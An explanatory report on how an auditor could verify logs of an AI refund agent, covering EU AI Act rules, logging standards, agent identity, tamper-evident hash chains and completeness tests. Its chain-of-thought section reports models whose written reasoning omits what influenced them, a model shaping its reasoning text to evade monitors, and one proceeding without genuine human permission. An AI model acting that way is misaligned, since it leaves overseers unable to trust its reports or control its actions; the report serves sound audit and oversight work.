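Without the instructions, the inputs and the reasoning text, the auditor could still conclude that Cole approved the $640 refund in time. But they could not judge whether the refund was correct, or whether Cole saw the same photos as the agent. A claim that the agent decides refunds fairly would depend almost entirely on these three fields, so the company needs to know what it wants to claim before it can decide what to log.

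### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which almost certainly leaves out the refund agent, but its rules are still the obvious reference for what a legislator considers enough. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the logs should help identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its use.

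Article 12 lists specific fields for only one use, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces). Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This is close to what the refund auditor wants, including a named person. For hiring or credit scoring, the provider chooses the fields.

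Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), the new dates apply to both providers and deployers.

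Six months of logs is not enough for a yearly audit. If the retailer kept its logs for six months and the auditor started work on February 1, the logs would go back only to the start of August. If large refunds were spread evenly over the year, about 7,000 of the 12,060 would have no log.

### Technical standards are mostly drafts

Standards bodies are filling in what Article 12 leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging for AI systems, had reached its final draft. By November, DIN, the German standards body, listed it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, with the European version still a final draft. A related European standard, EN 18229-1, is further behind. BSI, the British standards body, released it as a draft for comment in May, under the title *BS EN 18229-1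 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European versions matter because a company that follows them will be presumed to meet the Act's duties once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal.

VDE's summary of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 suggests that an auditor could not rely on the draft alone. The draft has systems write log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring runs its checks, and when a person steps in. The required content is mostly about errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps, together with times and component identifiers. But an unapproved $640 refund that goes through smoothly produces no error. The draft includes user IDs only where privacy permits and sets no fixed format. The retailer could probably follow the draft and still be unable to name the employee who approved a refund.

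OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides tools that software uses to record its own activity. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of items such as a model call or an agent's ID, which would help an auditor read logs from many companies consistently. Their weakness is that they leave some records optional. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software "MAY" capture what users send to the model and what it replies. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how a programmer can add recording to an AI application with one line of code, but must turn on the capture of prompts and replies separately. The guide from Axiom, a logging company, calls for the agent's ID only "when available". A retailer that installs the tools and keeps the default settings may therefore record every model call but not what the customer wrote or which agent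 replied.

The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, noted that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they still had "Development" status and no official release in late August.

### Agent identity and delegation

A log can name an agent only if the agent has its own identity. That requires a unique identifier, some proof that the program using the identifier is that agent, and a record of what the agent may do and for whom. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Attribit's *What NIST's AI Agent Governance Work Means for Your Board* lists the paper's five areas as identification, authorization, access delegation,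 logging and transparency, and tracking data flows. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The paper is not binding and NIST is still collecting comments, so auditors cannot yet use it as a standard.

Some of the most relevant ideas are in Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. One of them, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would link a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, the authorization and the action, because existing logs often capture isolated events. For the $640 refund, these are the customer's request, the refund team's assignment of the work to the agent, Cole's approval and the payment. Their records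 sit in different systems, so the draft would pass shared audit information from one system to the next, and the auditor could join the records without guessing from names and times.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust. Its abstract does not list human approval as a mandatory field, and the draft is an individual submission with no formal standing. In another draft from the IETF (2026), the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so the agent cannot forge its own log. The retailer could still forge the log if it ran the platform.

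### What the chain of thought can prove

If an agent's log includes its chain of thought, an auditor can see what the model wrote but not necessarily why it acted. For the $640 refund, the model wrote that the damage was visible and the request was within 30 days, but the text doesn't establish that those were the reasons for the refund.

Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it matches what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness into testable conditions. The text must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that it contains everything from the prompt that affected the answer; and necessary, meaning that changing the text would change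 the answer. Suppose the customer had also threatened to post a bad review, and the agent paid because of the threat but wrote only about the cracked drum. The text would be accurate about the drum but incomplete.

Experiments show that a model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time, according to the review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

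Some reasoning text can still be useful despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single rate applies to every agent. In the refund example, checking a photo and a purchase date is easy for a current model. The agent probably doesn't need to write anything down to decide, and in that case its text is least likely to show why it decided as it did.

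OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that reasoning text is becoming less useful as evidence. After Astra did a task, a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, based on only its chain of thought, only its actions, or everything. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much monitors could learn from the chain of thought compared with earlier models. It attributes this mostly to Astra writing shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence, and writing almost no reasoning more often than earlier models did.

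In a few tests, the problem remained even when the reasoning was long. In one, testers changed the prompt for a set of health questions in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Private reasoning does not always reveal more than the final answer, so auditors should ask for both.

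Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning text. OpenAI gave models instructions about this text, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

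Some results from the same tests are reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary text on another subject. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. Many of the worrying results also came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But a developer has little reason to exaggerate this kind of weakness in its own product, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

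The agent's reasoning text is more useful when it counts against the agent. OpenAI's system card reports how Astra behaved in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Astra often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. If the refund agent's reasoning showed something similar, the auditor would have a strong reason to examine the approval. The words "approval received" in the reasoning would be no better evidence that the refund was approved than the closing note.

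The retailer may not have the agent's full reasoning, because the developer can withhold it. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. The retailer should therefore record whether it holds the full text, a summary or nothing.

### What to keep, and for how long

Storage is cheap for an agent like the retailer's. A year's transcripts would take up about 20 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes of text per request. Ten megabytes of photos per request would add two terabytes, which would cost hundreds of dollars a year to store. Storage would cost far more for agents that work for days at a time or record video of a screen.

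Privacy is a bigger constraint. OpenObserve, another logging company, points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it, but they usually need the prompt and the reply to understand a model's bad answer. Logging conventions leave out these sensitive parts by default. A customer asking for a refund on a medical device may describe an illness, and a photo sent with the request may show the inside of a home.

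For customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data deleted, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for legal claims. The retailer can reduce the conflict by storing customers' names and messages separately from the approvals and payments, linked by a case number. When it deletes a message, it should leave a marker with the date and the reason, so that the auditor can tell a lawful deletion from a missing record.

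Approval records also contain personal data about employees, including how quickly each one clicks. The retailer cannot remove the names without giving up a claim about "a named employee", but it can limit who sees them.

Trade secrets create a similar problem. For example, if the retailer's instructions to the agent describe which refund patterns trigger a fraud check, a leak would help fraudsters. The auditor can usually read the instructions on the retailer's premises and take away only the version number and the few lines that bear on the claim. The ISO draft would allow outsiders access to logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. An auditor covered by California's AB 1405 must keep supporting documents for at least ten years, and so has good reason to copy as little as possible.

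How long to keep each field depends on which claims it supports. The approvals, both copies of each tool call, the times, the versions, the settings history, the alerts and the list of gaps take up little space and contain few sensitive customer details. The retailer should keep them until the audit and any dispute about the refunds have ended, which may take several years. It can delete the messages, photos and reasoning text sooner, perhaps when the audit closes, except those for refunds that are exceptions or still in dispute.

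A technical standard may not support these retention periods. According to VDE's account of the ISO draft, companies should store logs long term only when regulatory or legal purposes require it, and a promise to an insurer may not obviously qualify. Writing the retention period into the insurance contract would give the retailer a clearer reason to keep the records. The retailer should also suspend routine deletion when the audit begins. If it kept deleting logs once they were six months old, the auditor would lose another month of evidence for each month the audit lasted.

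## Who keeps the records, and how later changes can be detected

A log that the retailer keeps for several years helps an auditor only if nobody has quietly changed it. The evidence keeper is whoever stores the records and could alter, withhold or delete them. By default this is the team that runs the refund agent, which has the most to lose if large refunds went out without approval. The retailer can give the job to someone else, and it can build a tamper-evident log, a record store in which people can detect later changes. A tamper-evident log doesn't stop its keeper from refusing to hand it over, and an honest outside keeper may receive a log that someone has already edited.

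### Six possible keepers

| Keeper | Who could alter or delete records | Who could withhold them | Who pays | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the agent | The team, and the agent if it has the team's permissions | The team | The retailer, almost nothing extra | Nothing new |
| A separate department, such as IT security | That department, and managers senior to both teams | The same managers | The retailer, in staff time | More employees can see customers' messages |
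| A cloud or model provider | The retailer through its own account, and the provider | The provider by blocking the account, or the retailer by keeping the encryption keys | The retailer, in storage fees | Little if the retailer encrypts the files; a model provider already sees the prompts |
| A paid custodian | The custodian | The custodian, over unpaid fees or to please its client | The retailer, in set-up costs and a yearly fee | The full records reach another company |
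| The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, from later auditors or readers | The retailer, through the audit fee | Customers' data leaves the retailer |
| A regulator | The regulator's staff | The regulator, from private auditors and the public | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies | A public body holds customers' data |

Moving the log to IT security protects it from the agent and its engineers. An agent with broad permissions might, for example, delete log files while tidying a folder. The move gives less protection against a finance director who manages both IT security and the engineers.

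A company can still control records that it stores with a cloud provider. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) discusses comments in which companies explained that cloud customers control access to their own files and often encrypt them. If the retailer's log sits in the retailer's cloud account, an engineer with the right password may be able to delete it, and the provider may have only encrypted files to give the auditor. The model's developer is better placed in one respect, because it receives the agent's prompts and returns the replies. But it may delete its copies after a few weeks, it cannot see the approval screen, and it has its own reputation to protect if the model misbehaved.

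Auditors are not always safe keepers of records either. In 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, shredded large numbers of Enron documents as an investigation approached. An auditor that ran the retailer's log would also later be checking its own work, which California's AB 1405 forbids. Regulators have the strongest powers but no obvious reason to store refund logs.

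An outside keeper usually needs only short codes calculated from the log, which are enough to reveal a later change and contain no customer data. The full records can stay with the retailer.

### What the SEC requires of securities firms

Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, have followed detailed record-keeping rules for decades. The main one is Rule 17a-4, which was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Until the SEC amended it in 2022, the rule required firms to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

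Many firms ran their business on ordinary systems and copied records into a WORM store only to comply. SEC examiners typically took records from the ordinary systems, which were easier to search, and used the WORM copies only when they suspected alteration.

The 2022 amendments let firms choose between WORM and a full change history, which the SEC calls an audit trail. The history must include every modification and deletion, when it was made and, if applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original of any changed or deleted record. The SEC estimated that a large firm would pay $10 million to build a WORM system and $1.2 million a year to maintain it, compared with $1 million and $120,000 a year for a change history. The WORM figures came from the trade groups that wanted the rule relaxed, so they may be high. For small firms, the SEC estimated that a change history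 would cost $100,000 plus $12,000 a year, which is probably closer to what the retailer would pay.

Some in the industry wanted a looser standard that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because examiners can check whether each of its own two options produces a specific result. The retailer's auditor could run a similar test by watching an employee change a dummy approval record and then asking to see the original.

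Two of the SEC's concessions to the industry would be mistakes for AI agents. The SEC requires the change history to identify a person only "if applicable", because a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. Under that wording, a refund agent could overwrite an approval, and the history would show the time and the old text but might not identify the agent. The retailer should record which agent and version made each change. The SEC also requires a change history only for final records. A broker-dealer needs one for its daily list of trades, but not for updates to the list during the day. If the retailer treated its approval list at closing time as the final record, a supervisor could change "refused" to "approved" at noon and leave no trace.

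### An outside party or an executive

Rule 17a-4 also covers what happens if a firm fails to produce its records. Before 2022, a firm that stored records electronically needed an outside party that had access to them and had promised to supply them to regulators. The SEC proposed replacing the outside party with a senior officer after firms complained that giving outsiders access exposed them to data leaks and cyberattacks. Other commenters replied that the outside party gave regulators independent access to the records and gave firms a reason to cooperate from the start.

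The final rule allows either an unaffiliated outside party or an executive officer. The executive can appoint up to two employees and three specialists to help but remains responsible.

The choice matters more for the retailer than for a broker-dealer. The SEC can examine a broker-dealer at any time and punish it for withholding records, so it has reason to rely on an executive's promise. The retailer's auditor has no such powers. An executive's signature would give the auditor someone to hold responsible, but the auditor would still have to get the log from the retailer.

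Companies that store a broker-dealer's records must make their own promises because they can cut off access. Since 2022, cloud providers have been able to sign a narrower promise to help regulators reach the records and not obstruct them. According to the SEC's summary of the 2022 amendments, this option is available only if the broker-dealer can reach its records without the provider's help. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to stop requiring such promises and reports that some cloud providers refuse to give them.

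FINRA, the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers, had also raised concerns about contracts that let storage companies delete a firm's records, typically over unpaid fees. The SEC considers such terms inconsistent with the rule. The retailer's contract with a custodian should ban them too, since a company in financial trouble is likely to have unpaid bills just when investigators want its records.

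### Wirecard and the need to reach the keeper directly

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not establish that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. The money was supposedly in accounts managed by a trustee, first in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. Both Philippine banks said Wirecard was not a client and the documents were fake. EY said it had received false confirmations. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with the Singapore bank, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

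EY got its evidence about Wirecard's money through the trustee and the company. The arrangement was independent on paper because an outside party managed the money, but asking the bank directly would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier.

The current US standard on such requests, PCAOB's *AS 2310*, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It would not have bound EY at Wirecard, which was not listed in the United States, but it deals with the same danger. For cash held by others, the auditor must either get confirmation from the outside source or look directly at that source's own information. The Federal Register notice (2023) lists this as a new requirement. According to Thomson Reuters, most auditors already confirmed cash, and Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said it made no sense to require confirmation of customers' debts but not of cash.

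Under the standard, the auditor chooses what to ask and exchanges the request and reply directly with the outside party. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor has to ask the outside party to resend it. Someone may have intercepted a reply if it comes from an unexpected address, has no signature or shows no sign that the sender saw the original request. An auditor can use an intermediary, such as an electronic confirmation service, but not if the company can override the intermediary's controls, for example through an ownership stake. The auditor also has to consider whether the outside party has a motive to give a misleading answer.

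Suppose the retailer pays a custodian to store its approval log. Following AS 2310, the auditor would find the custodian's address independently, look for ties between the two companies and request the log from the custodian. The auditor should also ask when each part of the log arrived. If the retailer uploaded the whole year in one batch last month, the custodian's copy is no better as evidence than the retailer's own.

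AS 2310 also notes that a blank form, where the outside party fills in the figure, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already contains it. So the auditor should ask the payment processor how many refunds above $500 it paid. If the auditor instead asked it to confirm a figure of 12,000, a busy employee might agree without checking.

### Linking the entries in a log

An auditor who cannot get records from an independent keeper can still detect some changes if the retailer's log is tamper-evident. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. For a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

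In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together. For the third entry, for example:

h₃ = SHA-256(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

The sign ‖ means the software joins the two pieces end to end. Because h₂ depends on h₁ in the same way, h₃ depends on every entry so far.

The table shows an invented five-entry log for an $800 refund that nobody approved. An engineer later changes entry 3 to "Supervisor approves $800". The hashes are also invented and shortened from the 64 characters of a real SHA-256 hash.

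| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:02, customer asks for an $800 refund | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. 09:03, agent asks a supervisor to approve it | b07c | b07c |
| 3. 09:08, approval request expires without a reply | 92e5 | 1d3b |
| 4. 09:09, agent sends the refund to the processor | 6ac8 | e40f |
| 5. 09:09, processor replies that it has paid | 35d9 | 8b72 |

If the engineer changes only the text of entry 3, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 1d3b but finds 92e5 in the log. If the engineer replaces that hash as well, entry 4's hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from 92e5. Correcting entry 4's hash causes the same mismatch in entry 5, and so on through the rest of the log.

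But an engineer who can rewrite the whole chain can recalculate every hash from entry 3 onwards. Even with a million entries, this should take a computer only seconds. An auditor who then checked the log would find that every hash matched. Someone could also delete entries from the end of the log without breaking any links.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a partial defence. The logging computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then derives a new key from it and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the computer at 3 p.m. gets only the current key and cannot forge the entries from 2 p.m. This works well against an agent that breaks into the logging system, but not against the retailer if it kept a copy of the first key, since it can derive all the later keys from it.

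### Lodging the latest hash outside

Someone outside the retailer has to hold a recent hash to protect the log against the retailer itself. Suppose the retailer's software sends the latest hash to the insurer every hour, and at 10:00 the insurer receives 35d9. If the engineer rewrites entry 3 at 10:30, the log's hash for 10:00 will become 8b72, and an auditor who compares the two will know that someone changed an entry from before 10:00. The engineer could have made the same change undetected at 9:40, because entries added since the last hash was sent can still be rewritten without detection.

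Hourly lodging takes very little storage. A year of hashes is 8,760 codes of 32 bytes each, or about 280 kilobytes. The refund agent pays one or two large refunds an hour on average, so only those records could be changed undetected at any time. With daily lodging, about 33 could be. The insurer also has to notice when an hourly hash fails to arrive, because otherwise the retailer could stop sending hashes for a few hours and rewrite the records from that period later.

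Hourly lodging is too infrequent to show whether an employee approved a refund before the retailer paid it. If the approval came twenty minutes after the payment, someone could still move it ahead of the payment in the log before the next lodging. To prevent this, the retailer could send the hash of the approval entry with each refund, in the reference field that many payment processors let merchants fill in. The processor would then hold outside evidence that the approval entry existed when the payment request arrived, though not that a person had made the entry.

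### Checking one entry among a million

A plain chain is slow to check because an auditor may have to process every later entry to confirm that one entry belongs to it. Ralph Merkle's *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987) describes a more efficient structure, the Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains.

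In a log of eight entries, an auditor can check entry 3 against the root using the entry itself and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so 20 hashes are enough to check one entry among 1,048,576. If the refund agent writes about five entries per request, a year's log has roughly a million entries, and the proof for any one of them is 640 bytes.

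Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach compared the two structures in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was in the log. Their tree needed 3 kilobytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

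The retailer could use such proofs to settle a dispute over one refund without showing the insurer any other customer's records. However, someone who guessed that a neighbouring entry read "approved, $640" could hash that text and check whether it matched a hash in the proof. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

The random numbers also make it easier to delete personal data. The log can contain a single hash of a customer's message and its random number together, while the retailer stores the message and number elsewhere. If the retailer later deletes both, the remaining hash reveals nothing useful about the message, and the rest of the log can still be verified.

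### Timestamps and public logs

Storing hashes with an outsider is an old idea. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service. Customers would submit only a hash of a document, and the service would certify when the document existed without reading it. The certificates were linked so that even the service could not easily backdate one. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, later published hashes in the New York Times, so a forger would also have had to change the printed copies held in libraries.

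RFC 3161, the internet standard for timestamping services, is simpler. The retailer sends the hash of its log, and the service adds the time, signs both and returns the result. In the EU, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate.

A timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the retailer's only log. A dishonest retailer could keep two versions, one with the unapproved refunds and one without, get both timestamped every hour, and later show the auditor only the second. Sending each hash to a single insurer prevents this, provided the auditor gets the list of hashes from the insurer.

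Public transparency logs prevent it too, because anyone can read them. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Google engineers developed it after intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites in 2011. Companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs built as Merkle trees, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The current specification is RFC 9162 (2021), which replaced a version from 2013.

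The operator of a public log could still show one version to the auditor and another to everyone else. Several independent observers can detect this by comparing the roots they receive. If the retailer published its own hourly root in such a log, the auditor and the insurer could check that they had the same root, and the public would learn nothing about any refund.

Some vendors will offer a blockchain for this purpose, but how well it protects the records depends on who runs it. A blockchain resists tampering because many independent computers hold copies. If the retailer runs all of them, the blockchain is a hash chain that the retailer can rewrite. In September 2026 the SEC proposed letting transfer agents, which keep the official lists of a company's shareholders, use a blockchain as the official list. According to Mondaq's *Recordkeeping In The Blockchain Era*, the proposal does not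 expressly distinguish public networks from private ones. Transfer agents would have to keep exclusive control of the list, guard against unauthorised changes and keep a history of each user's actions. Exclusive control makes sense for a firm that has to correct errors in a register, but it prevents an auditor from treating the blockchain as an outside record.

### Signatures on records kept for years

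Many of these tools also use digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Timestamp services sign the times they certify, and the retailer's approval screen could sign each approval. But a retailer that holds the signing key can rewrite its log and sign it again.

Most of today's signatures rely on either RSA or elliptic curves. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there from the start. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and have not named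 the algorithms or published their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

Both companies will move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Days before, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

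NIST's post-quantum standards replace methods for signing and for agreeing on secret keys, but not hash functions, which suggests that hash chains and Merkle trees are safe. The December 5 statement does not confirm this, so a cautious retailer could calculate each hourly root twice, using a different hash function each time.

Weak signatures are a particular problem for records kept for years. Suppose the insurer disputes a 2026 refund in 2032, and by then it has become practical to forge the kind of signature the approval screen used. The retailer could produce a signed approval for a refund that nobody approved. An employee who did approve a fraudulent refund could also claim that someone forged the signature. Switching to a stronger algorithm in 2027 protects approvals from then on, but not those already signed.

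*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1993) describes how to keep a signature useful as evidence after its method becomes forgeable. Before that happens, the keeper gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers both the record and its old signature. Anyone can later check that the signature existed when forging it was still impractical. RFC 4998 (2007) standardises a format for these renewals.

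Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their exact discovery dates, so an auditor cannot tell from what date to distrust an old signature. The retailer should therefore renew its timestamps as soon as it can. Hourly hashes in the insurer's own files are less exposed because a forger would have to change those files as well, but they help only if the insurer received and kept them.

The NIST standard SLH-DSA suits new log signatures well because it relies only on hash functions, which the log already depends on. Each signature takes up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is large for a website, but signing the log's root hash every hour would add less than half a gigabyte a year.

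Newer methods can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could not be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the industry is already changing its algorithms. That is reassuring for the long run, but the retailer should still expect to renew its old timestamps more than once.

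### What sealing a log cannot do

All of these methods seal whatever the software writes, whether or not it is true. If the agent's software writes "approved: yes" for a refund that nobody approved, the log preserves the false entry. The seal may even make matters worse, because readers may assume that an unaltered log is accurate. A log that the retailer sealed only when the auditor arrived is also weak evidence, since someone could have edited it before then.

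Hashes cannot be used to detect an event that the software never logged. Sealing the incomplete SWE-agent logs that Dai and colleagues examined would only have preserved the gaps. In the refund case, every hash could have matched and every hourly root arrived on time even though 60 refunds were missing.

Sealing would still help the auditor explain the 60 missing refunds. If someone had deleted them from the log after its hourly hash was lodged, the hashes would no longer match. If the hashes do match, the refunds either never entered the log or disappeared before the next hash was lodged, so the auditor should look first at how the agent's software writes its entries and at other ways of sending a refund.

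## Testing whether the records are complete and genuine

Even when the retailer's log is sealed, an auditor has to check that nothing is missing from it and that its entries describe real events. Most of the tests come from financial auditing. Their order matters, because an auditor who checks individual refunds before learning how the retailer produced the file may spend weeks on a file that leaves out the failures.

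### The tests in order

The auditor first checks how the retailer made the data set. Somebody wrote a database query, chose a date range and saved the result, and any of those steps can drop records. Suppose an analyst asks the database for every refund above $500 with the status "approved". The file will contain only approved refunds, so the auditor will find no unapproved ones however many records they test. An honest analyst could make this mistake because "send the auditor the approved refunds" sounds like a reasonable request. The auditor should read the query, or write it and watch it run, and note the time zone, the currency and the treatment of cancelled refunds.

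The auditor then compares the file with a total from outside the company. In the invented refund case, the processor has 12,060 refunds above $500 and the log has 12,000. Equal totals would not have proved that the lists matched, because 60 missing refunds and 60 duplicate entries would cancel out. Unequal totals can also understate the problem:

refunds missing from the log = 60 + log entries with no matching payment

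In the invented case, all 12,000 log entries match a payment, so exactly 60 refunds are missing from the log. If 15 of those entries had no payment behind them, 75 real refunds would be missing.

To establish that, the auditor has to match individual refunds from the processor's list to the log and from the log to the processor's list. The processor can't confirm approvals, so the auditor checks those against the retailer's other systems. If the log shows Dana Cole approving a refund at 10:14:32, the sign-in system should show Cole signed in at that time, and the staff rota should show Cole at work. A company could forge all three records, but it would have to keep them consistent across systems that different teams probably run.

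The processor's list can be incomplete too. If the retailer also pays some refunds through a second payment firm, neither list will contain them, but the retailer's bank statements will include money going to that firm. The auditor can also start from customers' emails, because a customer who complains about a late $700 refund is describing an event that should be in the log. With the retailer's permission, the auditor can also return a $600 item and check what the log records, though this tests only how logging works today, not how it worked last March.

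The auditor should next look for gaps in time across the whole log, not just among the large refunds. The agent paid about 1.4 large refunds an hour on average, so an hour without one is unremarkable. It handled about 23 requests of all sizes an hour, so an hour with no entries almost certainly means that the log stopped, unless customers rarely write at that time of night. If the software numbers its entries, the auditor can also find gaps by looking for skipped numbers, without any outside record.

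The auditor then compares what the agent wrote with what the company's software wrote. If the agent's closing note is "Manager approved, refund paid" and the approval screen has no entry, the agent may have acted on an approval that never happened. The auditor also follows up when the screen shows an approval that the closing note doesn't mention, since the approval may have arrived after the agent finished, or somebody may have added it later. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if the agent's software can write to both.

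Finally, the auditor asks for a list of what the retailer left out, such as test accounts, corrupted files, deleted messages and periods when the log was offline. The auditor should ask how many records each exclusion removed and look at some of them. The list should also cover activity that nobody recorded or watched. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research estimated in October 2026 that only about 75 to 94% of the traffic from agents running inside OpenAI on GPT-5.5 or an equally strong model was eligible for monitoring.

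The retailer may then sign a company attestation, a formal written statement that the records are complete. Like an executive's promise to produce records, this gives the auditor someone to hold responsible, but it adds little evidence about the log, particularly if the signer has never run these tests.

### What could explain the 60 missing refunds

The 60 refunds are 0.5% of the processor's total. Several quite different faults would produce the same number.

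| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Effect on reliance on the other 12,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| The two lists use different rules, such as different time zones at the year end | The 60 are in the full log of 200,000 requests under another date | Almost none, once the auditor applies one rule to both lists |
| The retailer's export left them out | They appear when the auditor runs the query without its filters | None for the log, but the auditor should recheck every other file that came from the same export |
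| The log was offline | The 60 fall within a few periods, and small refunds from those periods are missing too | Little, outside those periods |
| The agent paid them by a route that skips the approval screen | They share a tool or a settings version, and no system holds an approval request | Entries from the normal route may be sound, but the auditor has to look for further routes |
| Employees issued them by hand through the agent's account | The payments came from office computers, mostly in working hours | Entries about the agent's own work may be sound, but the account no longer identifies who paid |
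| Someone deleted them | Backups contain them, entry numbers skip, or the hashes held outside don't match | Severe, because whoever deleted entries could also have added approvals |

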